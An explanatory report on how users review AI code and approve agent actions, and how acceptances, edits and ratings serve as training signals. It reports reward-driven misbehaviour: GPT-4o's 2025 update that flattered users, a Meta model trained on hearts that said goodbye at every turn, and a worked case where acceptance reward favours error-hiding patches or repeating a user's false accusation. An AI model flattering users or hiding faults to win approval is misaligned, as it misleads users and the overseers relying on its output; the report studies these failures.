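One way to measure automation bias, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), is to count how often wrong advice overturns an initially correct judgement. Researchers can't count this from a completion log, because developers normally see the suggestion before writing their own version, so they plant faults and see who finds them.

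### What programmers check

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the checks participants had to run. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality. In one of these two tasks, the code was supposed to keep a running total of a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

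Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). The table shows how far they got.

| What participants did | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without such a targeted check. Most of the failures therefore came after some kind of review, in which participants reran an old example or asked the agent to check its own code. In five cases, they misread evidence of the defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

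People can also misjudge AI output when reviewing it is their only task. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested 86 Python programmers on short functions with AI-written assertions, which are lines that raise an error if a stated condition is false. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about as well as guessing, and were similarly confident about both. Comments explaining the assertions gave no overall benefit, and poor comments made the programmers more confident than no comment did (4.25 versus 3.99 out of 5).

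An earlier experiment, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), randomly assigned people to solve five security-related tasks with or without an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model. The analysis covers 33 people with the assistant and 14 without. Those with it wrote insecure solutions more often on four of the five tasks, yet were more likely to believe their code was secure. The study is weaker evidence about whether people read the code they accept, since they can read insecure code carefully and still miss what is wrong with it. The comparison group was also small, and two-thirds of participants were undergraduates.

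Laboratory studies may understate how much professionals check AI output. One of Dissanayake's participants reported putting in less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four tested experts on tasks from their own field. Three of the nine did too, but their evidence of bias was much weaker. In *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026), 11 of 16 programmers who let an AI write their code examined it by hand afterwards. However, Dissanayake's experiment shows that people can examine code and still miss the fault.

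### Approving an agent's actions

Users of coding agents can also accept actions before seeing them. By default, Anthropic's agent Claude Code asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file, but users can let it proceed without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure is over 40%.

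Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent before it stops.) Anthropic takes this as a sign that they have switched from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but a user who gets no permission prompts can only stop the agent by interrupting it. People who trusted the tool from the start may also be more likely to reach 750 sessions.

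Manual approval doesn't guarantee review either. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of permission prompts, and over time they stop paying close attention because of "approval fatigue". The 93% rate alone doesn't prove inattention, since careful users would also approve nearly everything if nearly every action were harmless.

Survey answers suggest that inattention is common. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 users of coding agents about seven types of action, such as running destructive commands and reading files that contain passwords. They found that 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference small enough to be chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy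 problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who didn't (70% versus 43%). The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so heavier use alone probably doesn't explain it.

A user's approval of a command is poor evidence that they thought it was a good idea, and automatic approval is no evidence at all. Suppose 40% of sessions use automatic approval, users approve 93% of actions in the other sessions, and all sessions contain the same number of actions. Counting automatic approvals as acceptances would raise the overall approval rate from 93% to about 96%, although nobody has judged anything more favourably.

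Interruptions are more informative than unreviewed acceptances because someone has to decide to make them, but they aren't all complaints. In Anthropic's data, users made 32% of interruptions to supply missing technical context or corrections. They made at least 19% because they had enough help to continue alone, wanted to take the next step themselves, or had changed the requirements, none of which implies bad work. Claude classified these reasons, so some classifications may be wrong.

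### How unread acceptances weaken the signal

Suppose 60% of an assistant's suggestions are good, and users who read them accept 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Now suppose users stop reading a random half of the suggestions and accept 95% of that half.

| | Users read everything | Users read half |
|---|---|---|
| Good suggestions accepted | 90% | 92.5% |
| Bad suggestions accepted | 20% | 57.5% |
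| Gap between good and bad | 70 points | 35 points |
| Overall acceptance rate | 62% | 78.5% |
| Share of accepted suggestions that are good | 87% | 71% |

The acceptance rate rises by 16.5 percentage points without any change to the model, so a company watching only this number would think the product had improved. If the company uses accepted suggestions as targets for supervised fine-tuning, 29% of those targets are now bad, up from 13%. Since 40% of all the assistant's suggestions are bad, acceptance still filters some of them out, but much less effectively than before.

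If a company trains with acceptance as the reward, good suggestions still get a higher reward on average than bad ones, but the gap is smaller when users accept without review. The trainer then needs about five times as many labels to tell good suggestions from bad with the same certainty. A company with enough users could collect that many.

More data doesn't help if users decide what to read by how a suggestion looks. Suppose a bad suggestion looks so routine that users read it only 20% of the time instead of half the time. Acceptance then rises from 57.5% to 80% (0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 95%), a gain of 22.5 percentage points. Making the suggestion good, with users still reading half the time, would raise acceptance by 35 points. If users read every suggestion, making it good would raise acceptance by 70 points, and making it look routine would not raise acceptance in this way. Training on unread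 acceptances therefore rewards a model less for being right and more for looking right, which may be easier to learn.

The example also makes a generous assumption about how well readers judge suggestions. If Kaufman and colleagues' programmers had accepted every assertion they thought was correct, they would have accepted 74% of the correct ones and 51% of the incorrect ones, a gap of 23 percentage points. That gap is smaller than the one in the example, even though half of the suggestions in the example go unread, but assertions may be harder to judge than ordinary code.

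### Using reading time to filter the log

A company could give more weight to reactions from users who took longer. Suppose a timing rule keeps 80% of the reactions to suggestions that users read and 20% of the reactions to those they didn't. In the example above, the company would lose half of its data, but 80% of the remaining reactions would come from readers, and the gap between good and bad suggestions would widen from 35 points to 56.

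Reaction times probably can't cleanly separate users who review suggestions from users who accept them without review. In *To Tab or Not to Tab* (Hutchison, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 55 programming students used a completion tool that sometimes planted a wrong line, such as `count--` where the student needed `count++`. Students who took longer to react accepted fewer of the planted lines, but the correlation was weak (−0.26). Slower students also passed slightly fewer of the tests for the task (−0.17). Slow reactions may reflect careful reading or confusion, and an expert can reject a bad line at a glance.

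How often students pressed Tab was a much better predictor of accepting planted lines, with a correlation of 0.73. Part of that correlation is automatic, because someone who accepts almost everything will accept the planted lines too. A company could give less weight to feedback from such users, but it would also discount feedback from experts who accept nearly everything because the model is good at their routine work.

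Dissanayake and colleagues found a larger difference in time. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the defect, so the gap overstates how much longer they spent checking. The participants also wore eye-tracking glasses, but their eye movements didn't reliably predict who would find the defect.

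Asking users how thoroughly they checked a change may work better. Sixteen participants caught only one of two silent defects, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points higher out of 5 on the task where they caught it. Asking after every acceptance would annoy users too much, but a company could ask a small sample of users and compare each answer with that user's usual rating.

Discarding acceptances faster than a fixed cutoff is simpler, but it would remove the wrong ones. At the reading speed that Chitnis and colleagues assumed for text, a closing bracket takes 0.04 seconds to read and a 300-character function takes 12 seconds. A one-second cutoff would discard many justified acceptances of brackets and keep a function that the user accepted after two seconds. The cutoff should therefore grow with the suggestion's length. It should also apply to rejections, because discarding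 only acceptances would make short suggestions look worse than they are. Even then, a fast acceptance doesn't prove that the user never checked the code, because some developers accept code first and read it afterwards.

### Checking later, or checking a sample

Checking later whether accepted suggestions are still in place can capture judgements that users make after accepting. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites Sabouri and colleagues' finding that developers keep only 52% of AI suggestions in the end. Suppose that in the example where users read half of the suggestions, they later remove half of the bad ones they accepted and a tenth of the good ones. About 83% of good suggestions and 29% of bad ones then remain, which widens the gap between them from 35 points to 54.5. Users do no extra work, but the method detects only faults that someone finds, and people who are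 confident in wrong code have little reason to look at it again.

Expert review of a random sample can find faults that users never notice. If experts spend five minutes on each of 1,000 accepted suggestions, they need 83 hours and can estimate the share of good ones to within about three percentage points, provided their judgements are right. A large company can afford this, but 1,000 labels are far too few to replace millions of acceptances. The labels would be better used to find out which acceptances to trust, for example by comparing quick ones with slow ones. A company would also want tests or a second reviewer, because experts miss faults too. In Dissanayake's experiment, the seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects, compared with 17% for the six beginners.

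Planting faults, as in Hutchison's experiment, is a direct way to find out who is checking. In the worked example, someone who reads everything accepts a bad suggestion 20% of the time and someone who reads nothing accepts it 95% of the time, so five planted faults would usually tell them apart. But the company would be deliberately putting wrong code into its customers' files. Hutchison and colleagues had approval from an ethics board to deceive students in a single lab session. A company doing this in a commercial product would at least need users' consent and a way to remove the faults before the code ran.

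No published experiment seems to have trained one model on all acceptances and another on acceptances filtered in any of these ways, so the argument for each remedy relies on arithmetic and studies of users.

### Making checks cheaper

The remedies so far are meant to recover a signal from whatever checking users already do. Getting users to check more would improve the signal but give them more work. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), AI help increased developers' workload when they were trying to understand code, regardless of the code's size or their experience. The paper attributes this to developers having to understand the code and also compare the AI's output with their own understanding. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 83% said agents reduced their workload, but 59% found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they hadn't written.

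Some ways of making people think harder would defeat the purpose of a completion tool. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that people over-rely on AI less often if they have to decide before they see its recommendation. With a completion tool, a developer would have to write the line herself before seeing the assistant's version.

Tests may be a more practical aid. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) describes a tool that uses AI-generated tests to help people evaluate code suggestions. People using it reported significantly less mental demand and effort, possibly because they had concrete cases to reason about and fewer suggestions to evaluate. A user's answer about a specific test also gives a trainer more information than pressing Tab does. But the user has to judge the test correctly. Assertions serve a similar purpose to tests, and the programmers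 in Kaufman and colleagues' study did no better than chance at spotting incorrect assertions.

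## How suggestions shape the text and code used for later training

Suggestions can influence even users who read them carefully, so a user's acceptance is a less independent judgement than it appears. That influence can reach later models through three feedback loops.

| Loop | What happens | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion to user | A suggestion changes what the user writes, and sometimes what she thinks | Experiments with more than 4,000 people |
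| Log to model | A company retrains its model on acceptances of that model's own suggestions | Mathematical models, but apparently no published study of a real acceptance log |
| Public text to model | Accepted text and code go online, where companies collect them to train later models | AI-written code in public projects and collapse in experiments, but not the whole loop |

### What people write when suggestions are on screen

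In *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020) had 109 people each write captions for 12 images on a touchscreen keyboard. They counted a word as predictable if it was among the model's top three predictions before the writer typed its first letter, even when the keyboard did not show those predictions.

| When the keyboard showed suggestions | Words per caption | Predictable words | Unpredictable words |
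|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 14.6 | 7.9 | 6.7 |
| Only when the model was confident | 13.4 | 7.5 | 5.8 |
| Always | 13.9 | 8.3 | 5.6 |

People used about one fewer unpredictable word per caption when suggestions were always on (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 1.6). Some may have used "man" where they would otherwise have typed "hitter". Others may have skipped a word, because someone about to type "green tennis court" might see "tennis" suggested and leave out "green". The researchers proposed the second explanation after seeing the data, so it is a conjecture. In either case, a new model trained on these captions would get fewer examples of the words that the old model failed to predict, which are the words the new model could learn most from.

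Assistance can also make each text richer but the collection more uniform. In *Machine-in-the-Loop Rewriting for Creative Image Captioning* (2021), people who worked with a rewriting model wrote longer captions with more varied phrases, but their captions differed less in predictability.

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024), 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote about topics such as their favourite food and festival, with or without suggestions from GPT-4o. On a measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is the maximum, Indian and American essays scored 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations. A classifier could tell the two nationalities apart 90.6% of the time without AI and 83.5% with it. Indians describing Diwali without AI mentioned details such as worshipping the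 goddess Laxmi, while those using AI wrote more about sweets, gifts and family gatherings.

Agarwal and colleagues report that Indians accepted 25% of suggestions and Americans 19%. The first food the assistant suggested to Indians was always pizza or sushi, yet a company that compared its markets by acceptance rate would conclude that the assistant suited Indians better. The study also reports that Indians had to modify suggestions more often, in 63.5% of essays compared with 59.4%. That evidence is weak because the significance test treats 100 resamples of the same essays as independent data, and each group's figure varied by more than four points between resamples.

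Suggestions can change opinions too. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a post on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote alone, and the others had suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had set up to argue either for or against social media. People with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue its side. In a later survey, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group (d = 0.22). The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction (d = 0.19).

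Haste explains only part of the change in what people wrote. Those who finished in under 160 seconds shifted nearly twice as far as those who took four to six minutes, but the slower group also shifted. Filtering a log by reading time would therefore reduce the influence of suggestions but not remove it.

In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues report a similar effect in two newer experiments with 2,582 people. Autocomplete influenced people more than a static list of the same arguments did, and warning them about the bias didn't reduce the effect. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports a shift of nearly half a point on a five-point scale.

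Both Dolan and Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* report that attitudes shifted even among people who accepted no suggestions. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that attitudes shifted "even including" those people, which is more ambiguous because it could describe the average for the whole group. If the people who accepted no suggestions did shift, an assistant can change someone's text even when its log records only rejections.

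These opinion experiments used deliberately biased assistants and measured short-term effects, so they are better evidence of what suggestions can do than of what ordinary products do. Agarwal and colleagues' experiment is closer to ordinary use because they didn't instruct GPT-4o to favour Western answers. A company may find it hard to correct a bias by suggesting the opposite. Baumler and Daumé (2024), in *When Stereotypes GTG*, found that stereotypical suggestions biased what their 414 participants wrote, while anti-stereotypical ones had no reliable effect.

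A company could measure the influence of its own suggestions by turning them off for a small random group of consenting users and comparing what the two groups write. A trainer could also use the text from the group without suggestions to see how people write without the assistant.

### When a company retrains on its own log

Python programmers can test for an empty list with `if not xs` or `if len(xs) == 0`. Suppose the two forms are equally good and users accept each 30% of the time, but the first version of a model happens to suggest the short form in 55% of cases. Out of 1,000 suggestions, users accept 165 short forms and 135 long ones. If the next version suggests each form in proportion to these acceptances, the short form's share is 165 / 300, or 55%, so on average its lead persists but doesn't grow.

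It does grow if users accept the short form more readily, perhaps because they have become used to it, or if the tool favours the leading form by more than its share of acceptances. Write o for the odds of the short form (its share divided by the long form's share), r for the ratio of their acceptance rates and k for how strongly the tool favours the leader. Then:

o(next round) = (r × o)ᵏ

When k = 1, a tool shows each form in proportion to its probability. If users like both forms equally, r = 1, and the lead grows when k is above 1. Many tools are likely to have a high k because they show only the most probable completion, as Smart Compose does. In the extreme case, a model that gives the short form a probability of 55% shows it 100% of the time.

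The table gives the short form's share of suggestions in each round. In the last two columns, the tool sometimes picks between the forms at random, which is called exploration.

| Round | Proportional | Users accept the short form 10% more often | Tool squares the odds (k = 2) | k = 2, random in 20% of cases | k = 2, random in 60% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% |
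| 2 | 55% | 57% | 60% | 58% | 54% |
| 3 | 55% | 60% | 69% | 62% | 53% |
| 4 | 55% | 62% | 83% | 69% | 53% |
| 5 | 55% | 64% | 96% | 76% | 52% |

With 20% of suggestions chosen at random, the lead grows more slowly and eventually settles at about 89%. A small lead shrinks only when (1 − ε) × k is below 1, where ε is the share of suggestions chosen at random. With k = 2, more than half of suggestions would have to be random.

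Dividing acceptances by the number of times the tool showed each form is much easier. Both forms then have a 30% acceptance rate, and the company can see that users like them equally. This still takes some exploration, as with suggestions that a filter hides, but only enough to estimate both rates. With a method like Tencent's Echo, the long form would stay in the data anyway, because some developers would type it themselves.

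Exploration can't undo a change in users' taste. If people accept a short form more often because the tool has made it familiar, a random test will correctly measure their preference, even though the tool created it.

Chance can also change an idiom's share when data are scarce. With only 100 acceptances per round, the share would typically move by about five percentage points, even if the assistant showed each idiom in proportion to its current share. With a million acceptances, it would move by about 0.05 points. In a large product, random drift therefore mainly affects rare idioms.

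*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that if a reward describes how users select a model's outputs, repeatedly retraining on the selected outputs maximises the expected reward. This is good if the reward reflects quality, but the same process can eliminate a minority preference. With a 10% difference in acceptance rates, as in the table's second scenario, the short form's share would pass 99% after 50 retrainings, and people who prefer the long form would almost never see it.

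The result also depends on what drives users' choices. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) cites Wei and Zhang's finding that noisy or manipulated selection can systematically move the retraining loop away from what users want. Accepting suggestions without reading them is one source of such noise. In the paper's own model, outputs change users' preferences, which then guide the next selection. The model therefore combines retraining with the influence seen in the writing experiments.

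There is less evidence from real use. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) studies a broader loop in which people and language models reinforce each other's beliefs. In WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, it found drops in conceptual diversity that coincided with new model versions. The paper describes this as partial support for its hypothesis. The data come from chat, and they don't show that training on users' reactions caused the drops.

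### When accepted output becomes public training data

Accepted code can also reach models through public repositories, including models from companies that don't know it was accepted. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) found in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that training indiscriminately on model-generated content causes what they call model collapse, irreversible defects in which rare kinds of content disappear.

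Sampling alone can remove a rare technique from later training data. Suppose a model uses a certain technique in one function out of 1,000, and the next model trains only on 1,000 functions that the first one wrote. There is a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that none of them contains the technique, which would leave the new model with no example to learn from. A technique that appears in half of all functions has almost no chance of being lost this way.

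*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) replies that collapse depends on throwing the old data away. Its mathematical analysis uses linear regression, with each model generating the training data for the next. When new data replace the old, the error grows with the number of rounds n, roughly as:

n × σ²d / (T − d − 1)

With noise σ² = 1, d = 10 input variables and T = 111 examples per round, each round adds about 0.1 to the error. When synthetic data instead accumulate alongside the original human data, the error soon levels off.

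Even if a model's decline levels off, the model can still end up worse than one trained on real data alone. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites research in which this happened with accumulated synthetic data. Researchers also disagree about whether accumulation prevents collapse. According to *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025), some argue that it only delays collapse, and that each round of training may need fresh human data. Keeping old human data is clearly better than discarding it, but a model can't learn about a software library released last month from old data.

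Users reject some bad suggestions, and their edits add information that the model didn't have. The code they accept and edit therefore differs from the indiscriminate output that Shumailov and colleagues warn about. If the model stops suggesting a technique, users can't bring it back by choosing among suggestions, but they can by editing them.

Suppose a less common technique is the right choice in 1% of functions, and each new model suggests it half as often as it appeared in the training data. If users accept every suggestion, the technique's share of the code falls to 0.5%, then 0.25%, then 0.125%, and so on towards zero. If they correct a quarter of the functions that should use it but don't, its share falls to 0.63%, then 0.48%, and settles at 0.4%. The share stabilises because the edits add new human data, an effect that weakens when users stop reading what they accept.

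### How much public code is AI-written, and whether it is narrowing

*Who is using AI to code?* (2025) trained a classifier on matched human and AI functions, and estimated that AI wrote about 30% of the new Python functions that US developers added to GitHub at the end of 2024, compared with 23% to 24% for Germany and France. According to *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026), AI generated more than a quarter of new code at Google by October 2024, and engineers reviewed and accepted it. These figures predate most of the growth in coding agents, so current shares are probably higher.

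Precise figures deserve suspicion because detection methods can greatly overcount or undercount AI-generated code. In *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026), detectors flagged 82% of one project's code as AI-generated in 2021 and 70% in 2025. Few developers had an AI assistant in 2021, so most of that year's flags must have been false positives. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of more than 180 million repositories, found that searching only for bot accounts undercounts Claude Code's activity thirtyfold.

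Models strongly favor certain libraries and languages when the choice is left open. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025) cites tests in which the numerical library NumPy appeared in up to 48% of completions, even where alternatives may have suited the task better. Models also used Python for 58% of tasks where performance was critical and a faster language such as Rust might have been better. If developers accept and publish such code, popular tools will become even more common in later training data.

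Agents seem to use a wider range of libraries when they work in existing projects. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 pull requests and found a surprisingly diverse set of libraries. Agents imported a library in 29.5% of pull requests but added a new dependency in only 1.3%. One likely reason for the diversity is that people had already chosen most of the libraries. In a new project, an agent has more freedom to choose the libraries it usually uses.

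Coding style is changing, but it is hard to tell whether AI assistants are the cause. *code_transformed* (2025) found that function names on GitHub were getting longer and that more names used underscores between words, both of which are common in code written by language models. Some of these trends began before the models were in use. *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality* (2026) compared projects created in September 2025 and found longer names in those with signs of AI use. Those projects also followed each programming language's existing naming habits more closely, so there was no shift towards one style for all languages. The comparison can't show whether AI caused these differences, but one would expect tools that suggest the most probable continuation to reinforce styles that are already common.

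## What edits and acceptances show that chat ratings do not

Suppose Priya asks a chat assistant to draft an email to a customer whose order is late. The first paragraph apologises, and the second promises delivery by Friday and a refund of the delivery fee. She clicks thumbs-up and copies the text into her mail program. Before sending it, she rewrites the second paragraph because her company gives credit instead of refunds and she isn't sure about Friday.

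Her rating and her edit are both sincere, because the draft saved her time but also made two promises she couldn't keep. A company that logs only the rating will count the whole draft as a success, including the second paragraph. An edit is an artifact signal, meaning feedback a user leaves in the thing she is making, such as an email or a program.

| | Thumbs-up in chat | Edit before sending |
|---|---|---|
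| How often | Rarely | Whenever someone uses a draft and changes it |
| Who gives it | People who choose to rate | Anyone who uses the draft |
| What she has at stake | Almost nothing | An email to a customer under her name |
| Where the fault is | Somewhere in the answer, if there is one | The second paragraph |
| When it arrives | Seconds after the answer | Minutes or hours later, once she has thought about the promises |

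The right-hand column applies only if the company can see the email she sends. If she copies the draft from a chat window into another firm's mail program, the chat company sees the thumbs-up but not the edit.

Ratings can be rare. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that about 0.1% of the Meta AI chatbot's messages receive a Love reaction, a heart that users can attach to an answer. At that rate, someone who reads 20 answers a day would leave about one heart every 50 days. Hearts are also most common in personal writing, recommendations and conversations where users bond with the chatbot, so Priya's email would be unlikely to receive one. By contrast, Gao and colleagues argue that every natural use of a writing assistant produces an edit to learn from.

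The timing matters because first impressions can be wrong. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that ratings may reflect surface impressions or accidental clicks, and that users may discover a bug only later. Priya has more reason to check the email than to check her rating, although people also accept and send text they haven't read.

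### What chat logs contain

Companies can also learn from what users type next, as Cursor does with dissatisfied follow-ups. *WildReward* (2026) sampled 10,000 exchanges from WildChat and found that about 82% of follow-up messages gave no explicit feedback and 17% were negative, which leaves about 1% for praise. Most of the neutral messages were new requests unrelated to the previous answer. Satisfied users mostly move on, so chat logs contain little direct evidence of ordinary success, while acceptance logs contain a lot.

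Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found more feedback when they labelled 109 conversations by hand for *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. In longer conversations, more than half of the later user messages contained feedback. Part of the difference is probably due to their definition, which counted a rephrased request as negative feedback even if the user didn't complain.

Praise was rare in their data too, and some users praised a model for answering a request it should have refused. Prompts that drew praise were also slightly more toxic than random ones. Conversely, *WildReward* found users criticising correct refusals, and Han and colleagues found that a model trained to predict hearts sometimes gave low scores to valid refusals. Refusals probably explain few complaints, since they made up less than 3% of responses in Liu and colleagues' samples and were no more common among responses that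 drew complaints.

Even a specific complaint can be hard to use. Liu and colleagues had a stronger model answer the original prompts twice, once from scratch and once with the user's complaint. They then used a reward model, which scores answers, to compare the two. On one dataset, the answers written with the complaint won 48% of the time when the reward model was given the complaint and 19% when it wasn't. Many complaints may have asked for something the original prompt didn't mention, much as an ungrounded edit adds a fact the model never had. Training on these answers helped on short test questions but not on longer and more complex ones.

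### When ratings reward flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and the update's changes together weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy.

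This is the company's own early assessment, and it lists several changes, so it doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI also failed to catch the problem before release. Its live tests looked good, but they relied partly on thumbs ratings and users' preferences between answers, which flattery can inflate just as it can inflate the reward. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

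Meta's experiment is better evidence of causation. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a model that differed only in how much weight the reward gave to predicted hearts, then tested them on live users.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts per 100,000 messages | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 110 | −4% | 2.0% |
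| 0.3 | 128 | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so training made farewells more common. In some conversations, the most heavily trained version said goodbye at every turn. Both trained versions also had a more cheerful tone and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The model that predicted hearts was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, so this part of the reward did not favour accuracy.

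Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlate with continued use. When hearts made up a 10-percentage-point larger share of a new user's reactions or messages on the first day, the user's odds of still being active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This doesn't show that leaving hearts makes people stay, since people who enjoy a chatbot will probably both leave hearts and come back.

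### Choices made inside an editor

If edits and acceptances are better signals than chat ratings, they should at least lead to different conclusions about which models are good. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected choices between models inside a code editor. Its free extension showed two completions from different models, one above the other. Users pressed Tab to accept the top one, pressed Shift+Tab to accept the bottom one, or kept typing to reject both. Over three months, 1,642 users made 11,604 choices among ten models.

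Chi and colleagues ranked the models by these choices and compared that ranking with others. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings are in the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Compared with | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, coding questions | 0.62 |
| Chatbot Arena, all questions | 0.48 |
| Three automated benchmarks | −0.15 to 0.10 |

Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare two anonymous chat answers. Its coding ranking matched the editor ranking more closely than any benchmark did, so chat preferences gave some indication of what programmers would choose. But the comparison covered at most ten models, so the true correlation, measured at 0.62, could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to 0.9.

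Differences in the tasks, rather than in the kind of feedback, may also explain most of the remaining disagreement. Only 40% of Chatbot Arena's coding questions included any code, and only 2.6% asked the model to fill a gap in code, the task that made up most of Copilot Arena. Task type clearly affected the results. When Chi and colleagues compared front-end and back-end work with algorithm design, 28 of 90 win rates between models changed by more than 16 percentage points. To isolate the effect of the kind of feedback, researchers would have to collect chat ratings and editor choices from the same people on the same tasks.

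A different ranking isn't necessarily a better one. The study doesn't show which models made users faster or produced fewer bugs, and in Mozannar and colleagues' experiment, ranking three models by acceptance gave a different order from ranking them by how fast users worked.

The signal was also sparse. Users chose about one in 390 of the more than 4.5 million suggestions the extension served. Many suggestions probably never appeared on screen, because the median wait was more than a second even after Chi and colleagues reduced it. Still, seven choices per user in three months is far fewer than the hundreds of suggestions a day that Codeium reports for its own product.

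### How an accept button can be flattered

Copilot Arena's users chose the top completion 86% of the time, even though the software ordered the models randomly. This would happen if 72% of choices went to the top completion regardless of content and the other 28% depended on quality (0.72 + 0.28 / 2 = 0.86). Users took a median of six seconds to choose the top completion, so most weren't pressing Tab by reflex.

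Random ordering stops this habit from favouring any model, but the habit still weakens the signal. A model that wins 70% of the choices that people make on quality would win only about 56% of all choices. Detecting that smaller lead takes about 13 times as many choices.

An ordinary completion tool shows only one suggestion, so it can't reveal such a habit. Users may accept a suggestion because it is there, because it arrived quickly or because it looks like the code around it. No published experiment seems to have tested whether training on acceptance makes a model's changes smaller or more familiar-looking, but it is easy to construct a case with that incentive. Suppose a program crashes when a customer has no address. The assistant could hide the error with a two-line patch or fix how the program stores customers, which changes three files.

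| | Two-line patch | Three-file correction |
|---|---|---|
| Users accept it | 80% | 55% |
| Still there after a month, if accepted | 50% | 90% |
| Accepted and still there | 40% | 49.5% |

Rewarding acceptance favours the patch over the correction. Rewarding persistence reverses this, but only because people later replace half of the patches.

Edit cost can also reward agreeing with the user. Suppose Priya's notes for the email blame the courier, but the warehouse caused the delay and the assistant has the warehouse record. If the draft repeats her accusation, she sends it unchanged and the edit cost is zero. If the draft gives the true cause, she may put the accusation back, and her edit is counted against the draft. Edit cost would probably still penalize open compliments to Priya, since she would have to delete them before sending the email to a customer.

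### What the sent email leaves out

Acceptances and edits record what the user wants but not the interests of other people affected by the text or code. A user may make no edits to a misleading sales letter he loves, or to a web form that collects more personal data than it needs. Chat ratings have the same defect. Detecting such harm requires a separate check, such as a safety model or complaints from the people affected.

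The log doesn't contain Priya's reasons either, and her edit alone has several possible explanations. In chat, she might have typed "we don't refund delivery fees", which would explain the edit.

Many useful answers never end up in a document or codebase. If Priya asks whether a late delivery entitles the customer to cancel, a good answer may change her decision without changing any document. Chi and colleagues note that people asking coding questions in chat also want explanations or advice on which commands to run. A company that trained only on acceptances and edits would get no feedback on such answers.

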